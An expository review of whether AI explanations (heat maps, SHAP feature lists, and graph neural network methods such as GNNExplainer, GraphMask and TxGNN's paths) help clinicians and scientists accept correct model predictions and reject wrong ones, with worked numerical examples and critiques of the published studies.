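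Unlike a Grad-CAM map, this explanation names the feature the model predicted in each region. If the outlined skin doesn't have that feature, the clinician has a specific reason to doubt the diagnosis. The explanation is also more closely tied to the decision, since the model counts these features to reach its diagnosis.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports an experiment in which clinicians diagnosed images of melanomas and harmless moles, first alone, then with a model's predictions, and finally with both predictions and explanations. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the share of melanomas and the share of moles they classified correctly, rose from 66.2% to 72.3% with the predictions. Adding explanations produced no significant further gain (P = 0.34), but it did increase the clinicians' trust and confidence.

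A follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, had more encouraging results. The balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists was 79.9% with predictions alone and 82.7% when explanations were added (P = 0.013). Thirty-four did better with explanations, 20 did worse and 22 did the same. The effect is small, and balanced accuracy doesn't show whether the dermatologists rejected more of the model's wrong diagnoses or accepted more of its correct ones.

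In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, participants tried to identify genetic syndromes from photographs of faces, first alone and then with an AI prediction. Some also saw an explanation showing which areas of the face had influenced the prediction. When the prediction was right, participants' confidence rose by 0.409 with explanations and by 0.296 without them. When the prediction was wrong, confidence fell by 0.154 with explanations and by 0.056 without them.

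A good explanation should help clinicians reject wrong readings, but few of the experiments on images found that explanations did so. In one that did, the standard errors were large, a limitation noted in the paper, and participants changed their answers in much the same way in both groups. Wrong predictions still led some participants to abandon a correct answer. The finding is a reason for a larger study of explanations that mark specific facial features, since a specialist knows what each syndrome should look like.

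### Whether clinicians need explanations

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam conclude from the weaknesses of current explanation methods that clinicians cannot reliably use explanations to decide whether to trust a prediction for an individual patient. They recommend that hospitals rely on thorough testing of the model instead. They accept that explanations can help developers find faults in a model, as with the pneumonia model that had learned to treat asthma as a sign of lower risk.

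*To explain or not to explain?* raises related objections. Clinicians may care more about whether a system has proved accurate than about how it reached an answer. They may mistake a feature in an explanation for a cause of the disease when the model has found only a correlation, which could be due to chance. For some conditions, specialists disagree about the right answer, so there is no agreed standard for an explanation to meet.

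Testing measures a model's average performance, but a physician also needs information about the individual patient. According to Kayser and colleagues, one reason many clinicians want explanations is that they have to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. The follow-up with dermatologists suggests that an explanation with named features can improve decisions a little, and Kayser's results suggest that text and a heat map together can help when their quality matches that of the prediction.

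These replies show that clinicians need more than an average, but not that an explanation of the model is the best thing to give them. The physician in the hypothetical case needed to see the blood test and the man's ankles. Neither was on the X-ray, so even a faithful heat map of it could not have shown them to her.

The critique is also strongest for systematic bias, where the stakes are highest. In Jabbour's trial, each clinician had to notice that a patch of colour lay over bone and work out that the model was responding to age. By testing the model separately on patients over 80, a hospital could have found the fault before any clinician saw a prediction.

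## Do explanations help clinicians reject wrong risk scores and treatment advice?

A physician who doubts a heat map can look at the X-ray again, but there is no image to check a risk score or treatment recommendation against. To judge whether a patient is likely to deteriorate, or which of two dozen drugs would suit her, a clinician has to reconsider the history, blood tests and options, which is much of the work the software was meant to save. If people check only when it takes little effort, explanations could be especially useful here, provided they reduce that effort.

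### What a list of influential factors shows

Risk scores often come with a feature list, which names the factors that influenced the score. SHAP, a common way to calculate this list, divides the difference between the patient's score and a reference score among the factors. It adds the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each with the average change it makes to the score. For example, a model might give every patient 0.4 points, add 1.0 if the patient has both fast breathing and low blood pressure, and add 0.7 if the patient is over 80. A patient with all three factors scores 2.1. Compared with a patient who has none of them, SHAP credits age with 0.7 and the other two factors with 0.5 each, because the extra point appears only when the second of those two is added, and each is added second in half of the orders.

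The feature list describes only the model. It shows that low blood pressure raised the score, but not whether low blood pressure is a cause of the illness, a result of it or a side effect of a drug. It also leaves out anything the model wasn't given. Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, studied CORONET, a tool that helps clinicians decide whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19 to hospital. CORONET considers only how severe the COVID-19 is. If a patient has a dangerous complication of chemotherapy, the list still ranks the usual factors and doesn't show that the main problem is something other than COVID-19.

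### Wrong advice with a feature list

*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest of these experiments to vary both the explanation and the correctness of the advice. In it, 220 American clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, chose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. Each patient had already tried one antidepressant without success and had a condition that made some others a poor choice. The clinicians made five choices alone and 12 with a simulated model's recommendation, which was right eight times and wrong four times.

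Some recommendations came without an explanation. Others came with a feature list of four facts from the patient's history, or with specialists' prescribing rules, such as favouring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia. Still others had a placebo, a sentence stating only that the recommendations were based on the patient's diagnosis codes. Five experts in psychiatric drugs had rated each possible choice as 0 (worst), 0.5 (fair) or 1 (best). The table gives the clinicians' average scores.

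| Explanation | Recommendation right | Recommendation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Feature list | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Clinicians' mean accuracy was 0.357 when they chose treatments without recommendations. Wrong recommendations lowered it to 0.299 (p = 0.0018), and the drop was largest when the recommendation came with the feature list (p = 0.004). Jacobs and colleagues conclude that explanations did not solve the problem of wrong recommendations and can make over-reliance worse.

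The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but the second is not. The significant drop is relative to clinicians who had no recommendation. Compared with similar wrong advice without an explanation, the feature list lowered the score by only 0.036, and the experiment found no significant difference between the types of explanation. Each clinician saw just one wrong recommendation with each type, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

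When the advice was wrong, clinicians did best if they saw the prescribing rules. The rules may have helped them check the recommendation, since a rule about a drug and a symptom is a medical claim that a psychiatrist can compare with the patient's record. But the advantage over unexplained advice was small and not statistically significant.

Clinicians lost far more by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice. Accepting every recommendation would have given them an average score of 0.667, but with the model's help they averaged 0.356, almost exactly what they scored alone. The researchers had labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model, so clinicians could not learn that the advice was usually right. The scores measure agreement with five academics from the north-eastern United States, in a field where several drugs are often reasonable, so some of the choices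 scored as wrong may have been defensible.

The CORONET study suggests the opposite. Wysocki and colleagues asked 23 health professionals whether to admit or discharge ten invented patients. For the first five, participants saw a recommendation and a score from 0 to 3 on a coloured bar. For the other five, they also saw a SHAP feature list and a plot of earlier patients' scores and outcomes. In each half, the tool wrongly recommended discharging one patient who needed admission because of complications or risks from cancer treatment.

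Of the 23, 15 (65%) followed the wrong recommendation without the explanation and 11 (48%) did so with it. The explanation may have helped, perhaps because the plot showed that the tool had given low scores to some patients who later died. But each rate comes from a single patient, the two patients had different problems, and everyone saw them in the same order. The second patient's need for admission may simply have been easier to recognise.

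### Studies that report better discrimination

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviews 140 studies, 53 of which dealt with explanations or displays of uncertainty. In 38 of the 53, these features improved people's understanding of the system or their diagnostic accuracy. In 22, some formats took more effort to use or led people to rely on the system too much. At least seven studies reported both kinds of result.

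These counts can't settle the question, because they give small and large studies equal weight and the reviewers did not formally assess the risk of bias. Most of the studies also measured something other than appropriate reliance. Of the 57 studies in the whole review that measured trust, only six measured whether that trust matched the system's performance.

Strong and colleagues describe an experiment by Naiseh and co-workers (2023) that addresses the issue more directly. It varied whether the advice to clinicians was right or wrong, and explanations improved overall performance, defined as accepting right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. This is encouraging, but a combined measure can improve without people rejecting more wrong advice, as it did in the used-car experiment. Strong and colleagues also list Naiseh's experiment and the CORONET study among three in which reliance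 sometimes came with over-reliance or a related bias.

### Quick agreement and slow disagreement

The CORONET study also recorded how long participants took over each patient. The table shows the median times.

| | Followed the recommendation | Went against it |
|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 48 seconds | 61 seconds |
| Score with explanation | 38 seconds | 84 seconds |

When the tool explained its recommendation, participants took more than twice as long to go against it as to follow it (p < 0.001). Wysocki and colleagues suggest that people who already agree with a recommendation may treat the explanation as confirmation and stop thinking sooner, while those who disagree may think harder, which could protect them from automation bias.

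The evidence for the first effect is somewhat better. Participants who followed the tool were ten seconds faster with the explanation (p = 0.04), while the extra time taken by those who went against it was not statistically significant (p = 0.17). But the cases with explanations always came last, and people often speed up during a series of similar tasks, as the crowdworkers who read biographies did. Participants also chose whether to follow the tool, so the longer times may mean that the explanation made doubters think, or only that doubtful cases took longer and gave people more reason to read everything on the screen.

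If the pattern is real, its effect on over-reliance depends on what the clinician thought first. A doctor who already plans to admit the patient would examine a wrong recommendation to discharge more closely. But if the doctor and the model have both overlooked a complication, the doctor would agree with the recommendation and only glance at the list of familiar factors. The explanation would then help least when the clinician and the model had made the same mistake.

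The explanation also did not give most participants a better idea of when to doubt the tool. When asked whether they understood when and why the tool went wrong, 57% gave the same rating with and without the explanation, and 17% gave a lower rating with it. Before the experiment, participants had agreed most strongly that they wanted to know how uncertain a recommendation was, but the tool did not show this directly.

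### Influence without trust

An explanation can change a clinician's estimate without changing how much the clinician trusts the system. In *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022) asked health-care workers to estimate a patient's chance of having a heart attack in the near future, then showed them a model's prediction and let them revise the estimate. Each participant judged two patients and saw an explanation of the prediction for only one. The explanation marked the past diagnoses that had influenced the model and the conditions that would have changed its prediction if present. The analysis included 28 people, of whom 20 were nurses and five were doctors.

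The median weight of advice, the measure used with the pathologists, was 0.31 with the explanation and 0 without it (p = 0.002). The model's prediction was treated as an estimate of 100%, so a nurse who started at 40% and gave the advice a weight of 0.31 would move to about 59%. Without the explanation, at least half of the participants did not move at all. Yet participants reported about the same trust in both versions (p = 0.881), and most found the explanation unsatisfactory. One doctor complained that it made the decision slower and harder.

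Panigutti and colleagues suggest that this influence may be a form of automation bias, but their experiment can't show that. It included only patients for whom the model was right, so moving towards the advice was an improvement. The same influence would do harm if the prediction were wrong, but whether it would be as strong is unknown.

In the antidepressant study, too, clinicians' opinions were a poor guide to their behaviour. Those who described themselves as extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those with no familiarity. Yet clinicians with greater familiarity rated the recommendations as more helpful, and they were less accurate. Experience of the technology may make people sceptical of advice they still consider useful. Careless answering could also explain the results. The researchers recruited through social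 media and paid each participant with a $20 gift card, and participants who rushed through, giving high ratings and picking drugs at random, would produce the same pattern.

### Treatment decisions with no agreed answer

Doctors treating sepsis often disagree about the right doses of fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues studied how explained recommendations influence prescribing in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023). The same researchers later continued this work in a simulated intensive care unit, in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI recommendations* (2025). Physicians assessed six patients with sepsis by reading their data and examining a mannequin, and a researcher playing the nurse then asked for the next hour's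 doses. Because no single dose was correct, the researchers classified the AI's advice as safe or unsafe, and doctors in a pilot agreed with 93% of those ratings.

In a physical simulation with six such cases, reported in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), physicians changed their prescription in 105 of 228 trials (46%) after seeing the AI's suggestion. Because this figure combines all the trials, it measures the AI's influence rather than over-reliance. It also does not isolate the effect of an explanation. Physicians' first prescriptions for the same patient varied widely. Those who missed the most unsafe advice had started further from the average dose, but the correlation was not statistically significant, so an unusual first prescription is not a dependable sign that a physician will accept dangerous advice.

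Physicians can resist poor treatment advice when it comes as a simple recommendation. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) first tested a model on the records of 6,928 patients. Its recommendations were better than the original clinicians' decisions overall, but significantly worse in complex cases. The researchers then gave 228 American critical care physicians six complex decisions with one of three types of advice. Those who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, whereas always following the model would have led them to choose it 31.8% of the time.

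Those two figures limit how much the physicians could have over-relied on the advice. The recommendation was not the best choice in 68.2% of decisions. Even if the physicians accepted every good recommendation, they must have found the best treatment in at least 36% of the decisions where the recommendation was poor, so they accepted at most 64% of the poor recommendations. A less prescriptive type of advice, which left more of the reasoning to the physician, led to the best treatment in only 42.9% of decisions, so giving clinicians more room to reason does not guarantee better decisions, at least when the advice is so often poor.

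In *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, Hussain, Lam and colleagues (2024) studied a different problem, in which a model contradicts a clinical trial. Thirty-two physicians, nearly all still in training, chose between two treatments, "red" and "blue", for 12 versions of a patient with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. An invented trial always favoured red. The physicians chose first after seeing only the trial results, again after seeing an invented model's predictions for that patient, and a third time after reading how well the training data represented the patient and how the model had performed in tests.

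In one version, the patient resembled those in both the trial and the model's training data, and the model predicted no survival benefit and worse side effects with red. Twenty-eight of the 32 physicians switched to blue. The study had no right answers, so switching wasn't necessarily a mistake, and a good prediction for one patient can reasonably outweigh a trial's average result.

In a more worrying version, the patient was too ill to have qualified for the trial, and 23 physicians switched to blue after seeing the model's prediction. The physicians then learned that the model had not been trained on any similar patients, which should have lowered their estimate of its accuracy. Their confidence fell, but only three of the 32 changed their choice. Staying with blue was defensible, since the trial did not cover this patient either, but most of the physicians who had switched because of the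 model kept blue after losing much of their reason for choosing it.

In a third version, nine physicians did change their choice after reading the information. But participants overall struggled to describe the tests they had read about, even when reading about them had made the model seem more reliable. Hussain and colleagues tested information about a model as a whole, not feature lists. A clinician would need this kind of information to know whether the model suits an unusual patient.

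### Two explanations for one prediction

Clinicians usually see one explanation, but developers can choose among several methods of producing it. Two methods may give different reasons for the same prediction, which researchers call the disagreement problem. In the constructed example, SHAP ranked age first, with 0.7 points, and gave fast breathing and low blood pressure 0.5 each. Another method might remove one characteristic at a time and record how far the score falls. Age would then rank last, because removing it lowers the score by 0.7, while removing either of the others lowers it by 1.0. The drop is larger for those two because the model adds a full point only when both are present.

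Both calculations are correct, but they measure influence differently. A clinician who thinks the model gives too much weight to the patient's age might reject the prediction after seeing the first list and accept it after seeing the second, even though the model, the patient and the prediction are the same.

Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, asked 14 doctors and nurses in Australian intensive care how they would respond when two methods explained the same alert differently. The alerts came from a tool that warns up to eight hours before a patient deteriorates, and each method listed the three main factors. For one patient, the first method's top factor was the vital sign that had triggered the alarm, while the second method left that sign out. For another, both methods included the relevant sign but ranked it differently.

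The participants were mostly untroubled. Six of them trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. One senior nurse would take an alert seriously even with a poor explanation, because staff would have to find out what was wrong with the patient anyway. This is sensible when an alert leads to a bedside examination, but it would be riskier with advice to discharge someone, because the clinician may never examine the patient again.

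They also showed this tolerance when every prediction they saw was correct, so the interviews can't show whether a strange list of factors would help clinicians notice a wrong prediction, or whether a familiar list would reassure them. Twelve participants said that agreement with their own thinking builds trust, and one senior doctor preferred a method because it fitted "my ground truth". Such agreement tests whether an explanation is plausible, not whether it is faithful to the model. If developers choose the method that clinicians find most convincing, its explanations for the model's mistakes may also be more convincing.

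### Agreement with the studies of images

As with images, there is better evidence that explanations help clinicians accept right advice than that they help them reject wrong advice. Neither Jacobs's feature lists nor Jabbour's heat maps clearly protected clinicians from a model's errors. In both settings, clinicians' opinions of an explanation were an unreliable guide to whether it helped them. Panigutti's participants disliked an explanation that moved them towards the right answer, and Kayser's participants liked the written explanations that led them to accept wrong answers.

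The model in the CORONET study did not account for cancer emergencies, and its explanations left them out, just as the blood test was left out in the hypothetical X-ray case. Clinicians therefore had to find evidence of these emergencies in the patient's record.

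## How is a prediction from a graph-based model explained?

Many models in drug discovery learn from graphs, which are sets of items, or nodes, joined by links. Explanations of these models' predictions point to parts of a graph, while the explanations described so far pointed to part of an image, a fact about a patient or a piece of text.

In a molecular graph, the nodes are atoms and the links are bonds. The model usually predicts a property of the whole molecule, such as whether it is toxic. In a knowledge graph, the nodes are things like drugs, proteins and diseases, and the model predicts a missing link, such as a disease that an existing drug might treat.

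Molecular graphs are much smaller than knowledge graphs. A typical drug molecule has a few dozen atoms, so a chemist can look at all of it with the important parts highlighted. *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing* (Huang, Chandak and colleagues, 2024) describes TxGNN, a model that ranks existing drugs as possible treatments for 17,080 diseases. Its knowledge graph has 123,527 nodes and 8,063,026 links, so an explanation has to leave out almost all of them.

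### From a graph to a prediction

A graph neural network describes each node with a list of numbers and updates the lists in rounds. In each round, it computes a message from each of a node's neighbours, combines the messages, and uses the result to change the node's own numbers. Researchers call this message passing. TxGNN's version is

new *h*ᵢ = *h*ᵢ + Σᵣ (1/*n*ᵢᵣ) Σⱼ *W*ᵣ*h*ⱼ.

Here *h*ᵢ is the list of numbers for node *i*, and *r* is a type of link, such as "drug targets protein". The nodes *j* are the neighbours joined to node *i* by links of type *r*, and *n*ᵢᵣ is the number of these neighbours. *W*ᵣ is a table of weights for link type *r*, which the network learns in training. The formula averages the messages within each link type, then adds the sum of these averages to the node's old numbers.

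Suppose each list has only one number. A disease has the value 1 and is linked to two proteins, with values 2 and 4, and to one symptom, with value 1. If the weight is 0.5 for protein links and −1 for symptom links, the proteins contribute 0.5 times their average of 3, or 1.5, and the symptom contributes −1. The disease's new value is 1 + 1.5 − 1 = 1.5.

After one round, a node's numbers depend on its direct neighbours. After two, they also depend on the neighbours' neighbours, because the first round has already changed the direct neighbours' numbers. To score a drug for a disease, TxGNN multiplies the drug's final list, the disease's final list and a list of learned weights together, position by position. It adds up the products and converts the total, *s*, into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A model for molecules often averages the lists of all the atoms and computes a score from the average.

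TxGNN therefore compares two lists of numbers, one for the drug and one for the disease, rather than tracing a path between them. Each list mixes information from many nodes, and separate software works out afterwards which links mattered to the prediction.

### Scores for atoms and bonds

Attribution methods give each atom or bond a score for its influence on the prediction. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues, 2023) describes several. The simplest to follow is CAM, which works on models that average the atoms' final lists of numbers. The score from such a model is an average of contributions from the atoms, so CAM can report each atom's contribution exactly. But message passing has already mixed each atom's numbers with those of its neighbours, so a high score for a carbon atom may be due to the nitrogen next to it.

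Grad-CAM, the method behind the heat maps in the chest X-ray study by Kayser and colleagues, also has a version for molecules. Like several other methods, it uses gradients, which measure how sensitive the prediction is to slight changes. Kakkad and colleagues warn that this sensitivity is not the same as importance. In a hypothetical example, a model predicts that any molecule with at least one nitro group (a nitrogen atom and two oxygen atoms) is mutagenic, meaning it can cause genetic mutations. If a molecule has two nitro groups, slightly weakening either one changes almost nothing, because the other is enough for the same prediction. A gradient method could then give both groups scores near zero, although they are the only reason for the prediction.

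Some networks learn how strongly to weight each message, but those weights may not show which messages a prediction depends on. Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020) tested this in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*, using a network that analyses sentences. They removed the messages with unusually low weights, which were 42% of the total, and the network's score fell by 16.1%. The score should have stayed about the same if low weights had marked unimportant messages.

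### GNNExplainer

Instead of scoring each part separately, GNNExplainer looks for a small piece of the graph that is enough to produce the same prediction. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, state its objective as finding the piece *S* that maximises

*H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *S*).

*Y* is the model's prediction and *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the prediction's uncertainty when the model is given the whole graph, and the second is its uncertainty when the model is given only *S*. The difference is called mutual information. Since the first term is fixed, GNNExplainer searches for the piece *S* that minimizes the second.

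Testing every possible piece of a graph is impractical, because even a molecule with 30 bonds has over a billion subsets of bonds. GNNExplainer instead gives each link a mask value between 0 and 1, which weakens the messages along that link. It adjusts these values step by step to keep the probability of the original prediction high, with a penalty for keeping too much of the graph. A second mask does the same for node features, such as an atom's element.

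Ying and colleagues tried GNNExplainer on a model trained with 4,337 molecules to predict whether a compound causes mutations in a species of bacteria. In their examples, it picked out rings of carbon atoms and two chemical groups, NO₂ and NH₂, that chemists already associated with mutations.

The masks contain fractions, but a user needs to see a definite piece of the molecule, so the software removes links whose values fall below a cutoff that someone has to choose. Ying and colleagues limited explanations to a size of 10 on their real datasets, while *Explaining Graph Neural Networks for Node Similarity on Graphs* (2024) uses a threshold of 0.5. The critical review *Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology* (Allemailem, Almatroudi and Alnajim, 2026) calls the threshold arbitrary. GNNExplainer has a penalty that pushes mask values towards 0 or 1, which makes the choice less important. But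 if many values stay in between, the displayed piece differs from the weakened graph that GNNExplainer was optimising, and the model might not make the same prediction from that piece.

The threshold can also split an explanation into disconnected pieces. Ying and colleagues expect the explanation of a prediction about a single node to be connected, because a link with no route to that node can't affect the prediction. *Explain Graph Neural Networks to Understand Weighted Graph Features in Node Classification* (2020) points out that the links with the highest values may not form one connected piece that includes the node. This can happen when a high-value link affects the node only through a lower-value link that the threshold removes.

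GNNExplainer normally computes a new mask for every prediction. *BrainNNExplainer* (2021) adapts the idea to diagnosis from brain networks and learns one mask for all the subjects in a dataset. A shared mask may reveal connections that are typical of a disease, but it can't show a clinician what was different about one patient.

### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the graph that would change the prediction. If the model classifies a molecule with one nitro group as harmful, the explanation might be to replace that group with a hydrogen atom, which gives a molecule the model classifies as harmless.

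A counterfactual explanation can differ from GNNExplainer's. In the example with two nitro groups, either group is enough for the prediction, so GNNExplainer could keep one and drop the other. A chemist who saw that explanation might remove the highlighted group and expect a safe compound, but the model would still predict mutagenicity. The counterfactual would have to remove both groups, which is closer to what the chemist needs to know.

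A search for the smallest change can produce a molecule that could not exist, or a change to a knowledge graph that makes no biological sense. Allemailem and colleagues note that the search needs constraints to prevent this. With suitable constraints, a counterfactual can suggest an experiment, since the chemist could make the altered compound and test it. If it still caused mutations, the model would be wrong about that compound, and the chemist would have reason to doubt how it handled the original too.

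### GraphMask

Schlichtkrull and colleagues argue that GNNExplainer is prone to what they call hindsight bias. Because it optimises a separate mask for each prediction, it can find a small piece of the graph that happens to reproduce that prediction, even if the model used much more of the graph.

They showed this with a network trained to predict whether a small graph had more links of one colour than of another. The network had to count every link of both colours. But when there were more links of the first colour, a single link of that colour was enough to produce the same answer, and GNNExplainer tended to keep only that link. Overall, GNNExplainer found 16.8% of the links that the network needed.

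Their alternative, GraphMask, trains a small extra network on many examples to identify which links the model doesn't need. For each link and each round of message passing, the extra network takes as input the numbers for the two nodes and the message between them, then keeps or drops the message. It isn't given the final prediction, so it can't select links merely because they lead to the right answer. In the colour test, GraphMask found all the links that mattered, and 98.8% of the links it kept were correct.

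GraphMask's objective is to keep as few links as possible while satisfying

*D*(*f*(*G*), *f*(*G*ₛ)) ≤ *β*,

where *f*(*G*) is the model's output for the whole graph, *f*(*G*ₛ) is its output with only the kept links, *D* measures the difference between the two, and *β* is the largest difference allowed. When GraphMask drops a message, it puts a learned substitute in its place. Graph neural networks can behave erratically when a node suddenly has far fewer neighbours, and the substitute avoids this.

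The colour test favours GraphMask to some extent, because its inventors designed the test. For the methods without definite keep-or-drop decisions, including GNNExplainer, the researchers tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 and used the one that best matched the known answer. Thresholds are harder to choose in practice, because a new drug prediction has no known answer to compare against.

TxGNN's explanations come from an adapted version of GraphMask. Huang and colleagues tested how well these explanations reflect the model, although Allemailem and colleagues found no biomedical evaluation of GraphMask in the literature they cite. The adapted version scores each link from 0 to 1 and keeps those above 0.5, on average 14.9% of the links. If that share applies to the whole knowledge graph, about 1.2 million links remain, too many for anyone to read.

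### From links to a path

TxGNN therefore shows only the kept links that form chains between the drug and the disease. It predicts, for example, that amyl nitrite might treat nephrogenic syndrome of inappropriate antidiuresis, a rare inherited condition in which the body retains too much water. The chain runs from the disease to the gene AVPR2, then to congestive heart failure, then to the gene NPR1, and then to amyl nitrite.

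A path like this is easier to read than a mass of highlighted links, and a specialist can look up each step. But the drug may not work as a treatment even if every step is correct. The links in this path are labelled only as disease-protein or drug-protein connections, so they don't show whether amyl nitrite makes NPR1 more or less active, which could decide whether it would help or harm a patient. Huang and colleagues use outside medical knowledge to argue that greater NPR1 activity could counteract the water retention.

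A path can also leave out part of what TxGNN used. Many rare diseases have few links, so TxGNN blends the numbers that represent a disease with those of similar diseases. Under its published formula, the similar diseases contribute 90% of the blend when a disease has no links of the relevant type and about 22% when it has five. GraphMask scores messages along links, but this blending happens in a separate step, so a path may give little sign that a prediction depends mostly on what the model learned about other diseases.

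### A five-node example

A hypothetical example shows how a threshold determines which path a user sees. A graph with five nodes has two paths from a drug to a disease. One goes through protein A, and the other goes through protein B and then inflammation. The explanation software has given each link a mask value.

| Link | Mask value | Kept at 0.4 | Kept at 0.5 | Kept at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
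| Drug – protein A | 0.58 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Protein A – disease | 0.55 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Drug – protein B | 0.95 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protein B – inflammation | 0.90 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inflammation – disease | 0.45 | Yes | No | No |

At a threshold of 0.5, the user sees one path, drug → protein A → disease. The threshold removes the last link of the other path, so the software doesn't show that path, even though it contains the two links with the highest values in the graph.

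At a cutoff of 0.4, both routes appear. If the software ranks them by the average value of their links, the route through inflammation comes first (0.77 compared with 0.57). If it ranks them by their weakest link, the route through protein A comes first (0.55 compared with 0.45). At a cutoff of 0.6, neither route is complete, so the user sees no path.

The model's prediction is the same at all three thresholds. But a pharmacologist who knew that the evidence linking protein A to the disease was poor might reject the drug at 0.5, take it seriously at 0.4 because of the inflammation path, and conclude at 0.6 that the model had no basis for its prediction. TxGNN lets users change the threshold. Trying several settings can show them how fragile a path is, but users who already favor the drug can also keep adjusting the threshold until a convincing path appears.

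### Explanations built into the model

GNNExplainer and GraphMask are post-hoc methods, which explain a trained model without changing its weights. Other models produce the explanation as part of making the prediction. In one type, described in a survey by Kakkad and colleagues, one part of the model selects a piece of the graph and another part makes the prediction from that piece alone. Kakkad and colleagues warn that post-hoc methods may pick out features that have only a misleading correlation with the answer, and that models with built-in explanations often lose some accuracy.

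A model can also build a path while making its prediction. Allemailem and colleagues give the example of MINERVA, which moves through a knowledge graph one link at a time until it reaches an answer. The path records the model's steps, but it may still be wrong about the biology.

The terms are not always used consistently. Huang and colleagues call GraphMask "self-explanatory", which sounds like the explanation is built into the model, but they describe it in their methods section as a step after training.

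DBR-X, which Gonzalez-Cavazos, Tu and colleagues (2026) present in *A case-based explainable graph neural network framework for mechanistic drug repositioning*, combines the two approaches. It makes a prediction by comparing a drug with earlier cases:

1. It finds the 15 drugs whose links in the knowledge graph are most like those of the drug in question.
2. It takes the patterns that connect those drugs to the diseases they treat, such as drug → gene → pathway → disease, and looks for the same patterns starting from the new drug.
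3. It runs a graph neural network on the paths it finds, and ranks the diseases they reach by their similarity to the diseases that the 15 drugs treat.

DBR-X uses the similar drugs and the borrowed patterns to make its prediction, so a user who sees them is seeing something the model used. However, the final explanation is a ranked list of paths that DBR-X produces after the prediction. It fixes the network's weights, learns a mask over the links, and extracts the highest-scoring paths. The mask favours nodes with a moderate number of links, and links that form coherent chains. These preferences may make the paths more sensible to a biologist, but they also let a path rank highly for reasons other than its influence on the prediction.

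Even with the cases built in, DBR-X ranked a known disease first more often than the models it was compared with (28.0% of tests, against 25.3% for the best of them).

The list of similar drugs could still mislead a user. DBR-X measures similarity by which types of link each drug has, not by what the links lead to. Two drugs that each target a protein match on that point even if the proteins are unrelated. A pharmacologist who sees that a drug resembles 15 others therefore cannot assume that they work in the same way. Gonzalez-Cavazos and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is simple and suggest adding information about chemical structure and pharmacology.

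## Can a graph explanation look right and still mislead?

An expert who sees a highlighted molecule, or a path from a drug to a disease, can easily confuse three questions that need separate answers: whether the prediction is right, whether the explanation is faithful to what the model used, and whether the explanation is plausible to someone who knows the field.

Suppose a model predicts whether molecules cause mutations. Nitro groups often do, so an explanation that highlights one looks plausible to a chemist. But many of the harmful molecules in the training data also contain chlorine, and the model sometimes relies on the chlorine instead, even though it has no effect in this example. The table shows what can happen when the model predicts that a molecule with both a nitro group and chlorine causes mutations.

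| Prediction | What the model used | What the software highlights | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Nitro group | Nitro group | Faithful and plausible |
| Right | Chlorine | Chlorine | Faithful but implausible |
| Right | Chlorine | Nitro group | Plausible but unfaithful |
| Wrong | Nitro group | Nitro group | Faithful and plausible |
| Wrong | Chlorine | Chlorine | Faithful but implausible |
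| Wrong | Chlorine | Nitro group | Plausible but unfaithful |

The chemist sees a highlighted nitro group in four of the six rows, and the prediction is wrong in two of those four. She cannot tell from the picture which of these rows matches her case. Highlighted chlorine would give her a reason to doubt the prediction, which helps if the prediction is wrong but could lead her to reject a correct one.

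Better explanation software could eliminate the cases where the explanation highlights the nitro group although the model used chlorine. It could not help when the model relies on the nitro group and is wrong because something else in the molecule makes that group harmless. The prediction is then false even though the explanation is accurate and the model's reason is sensible.

### Testing faithfulness

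Researchers can test faithfulness without knowing chemistry or medicine, because the tests examine only the model. An insertion test gives the model only the links that the explanation ranks highest and measures how well it predicts. A deletion test removes the same links and measures how much worse the model does. If the ranking is faithful, a small set of top links should restore most of the model's performance, and removing them should make it much worse. A stability test makes small random changes to the graph and checks whether the importance scores stay similar.

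Huang and colleagues ran all three tests on TxGNN. They also split the links at an importance score of 0.5 and measured performance with each part, using the area under the precision-recall curve. This area is high when a model finds most of the true drug–disease pairs without including many false ones, and it is 1 for a perfect model.

| Links TxGNN could use | Share of all links | Area under the curve |
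|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.890 |
| Those scored above 0.5 | 14.9% | 0.886 |
| Those scored below 0.5 | 85.1% | 0.628 |

TxGNN did almost as well with only the high-scoring links, about one in seven, as with the whole graph, and much worse with the rest. This is good evidence that the model depends on the high-scoring links. The worse result matters as much as the better one because a large knowledge graph repeats much of its information. If the low-scoring links had also given 0.88, the explanation would have been only one of several sets of links that were enough for the prediction.

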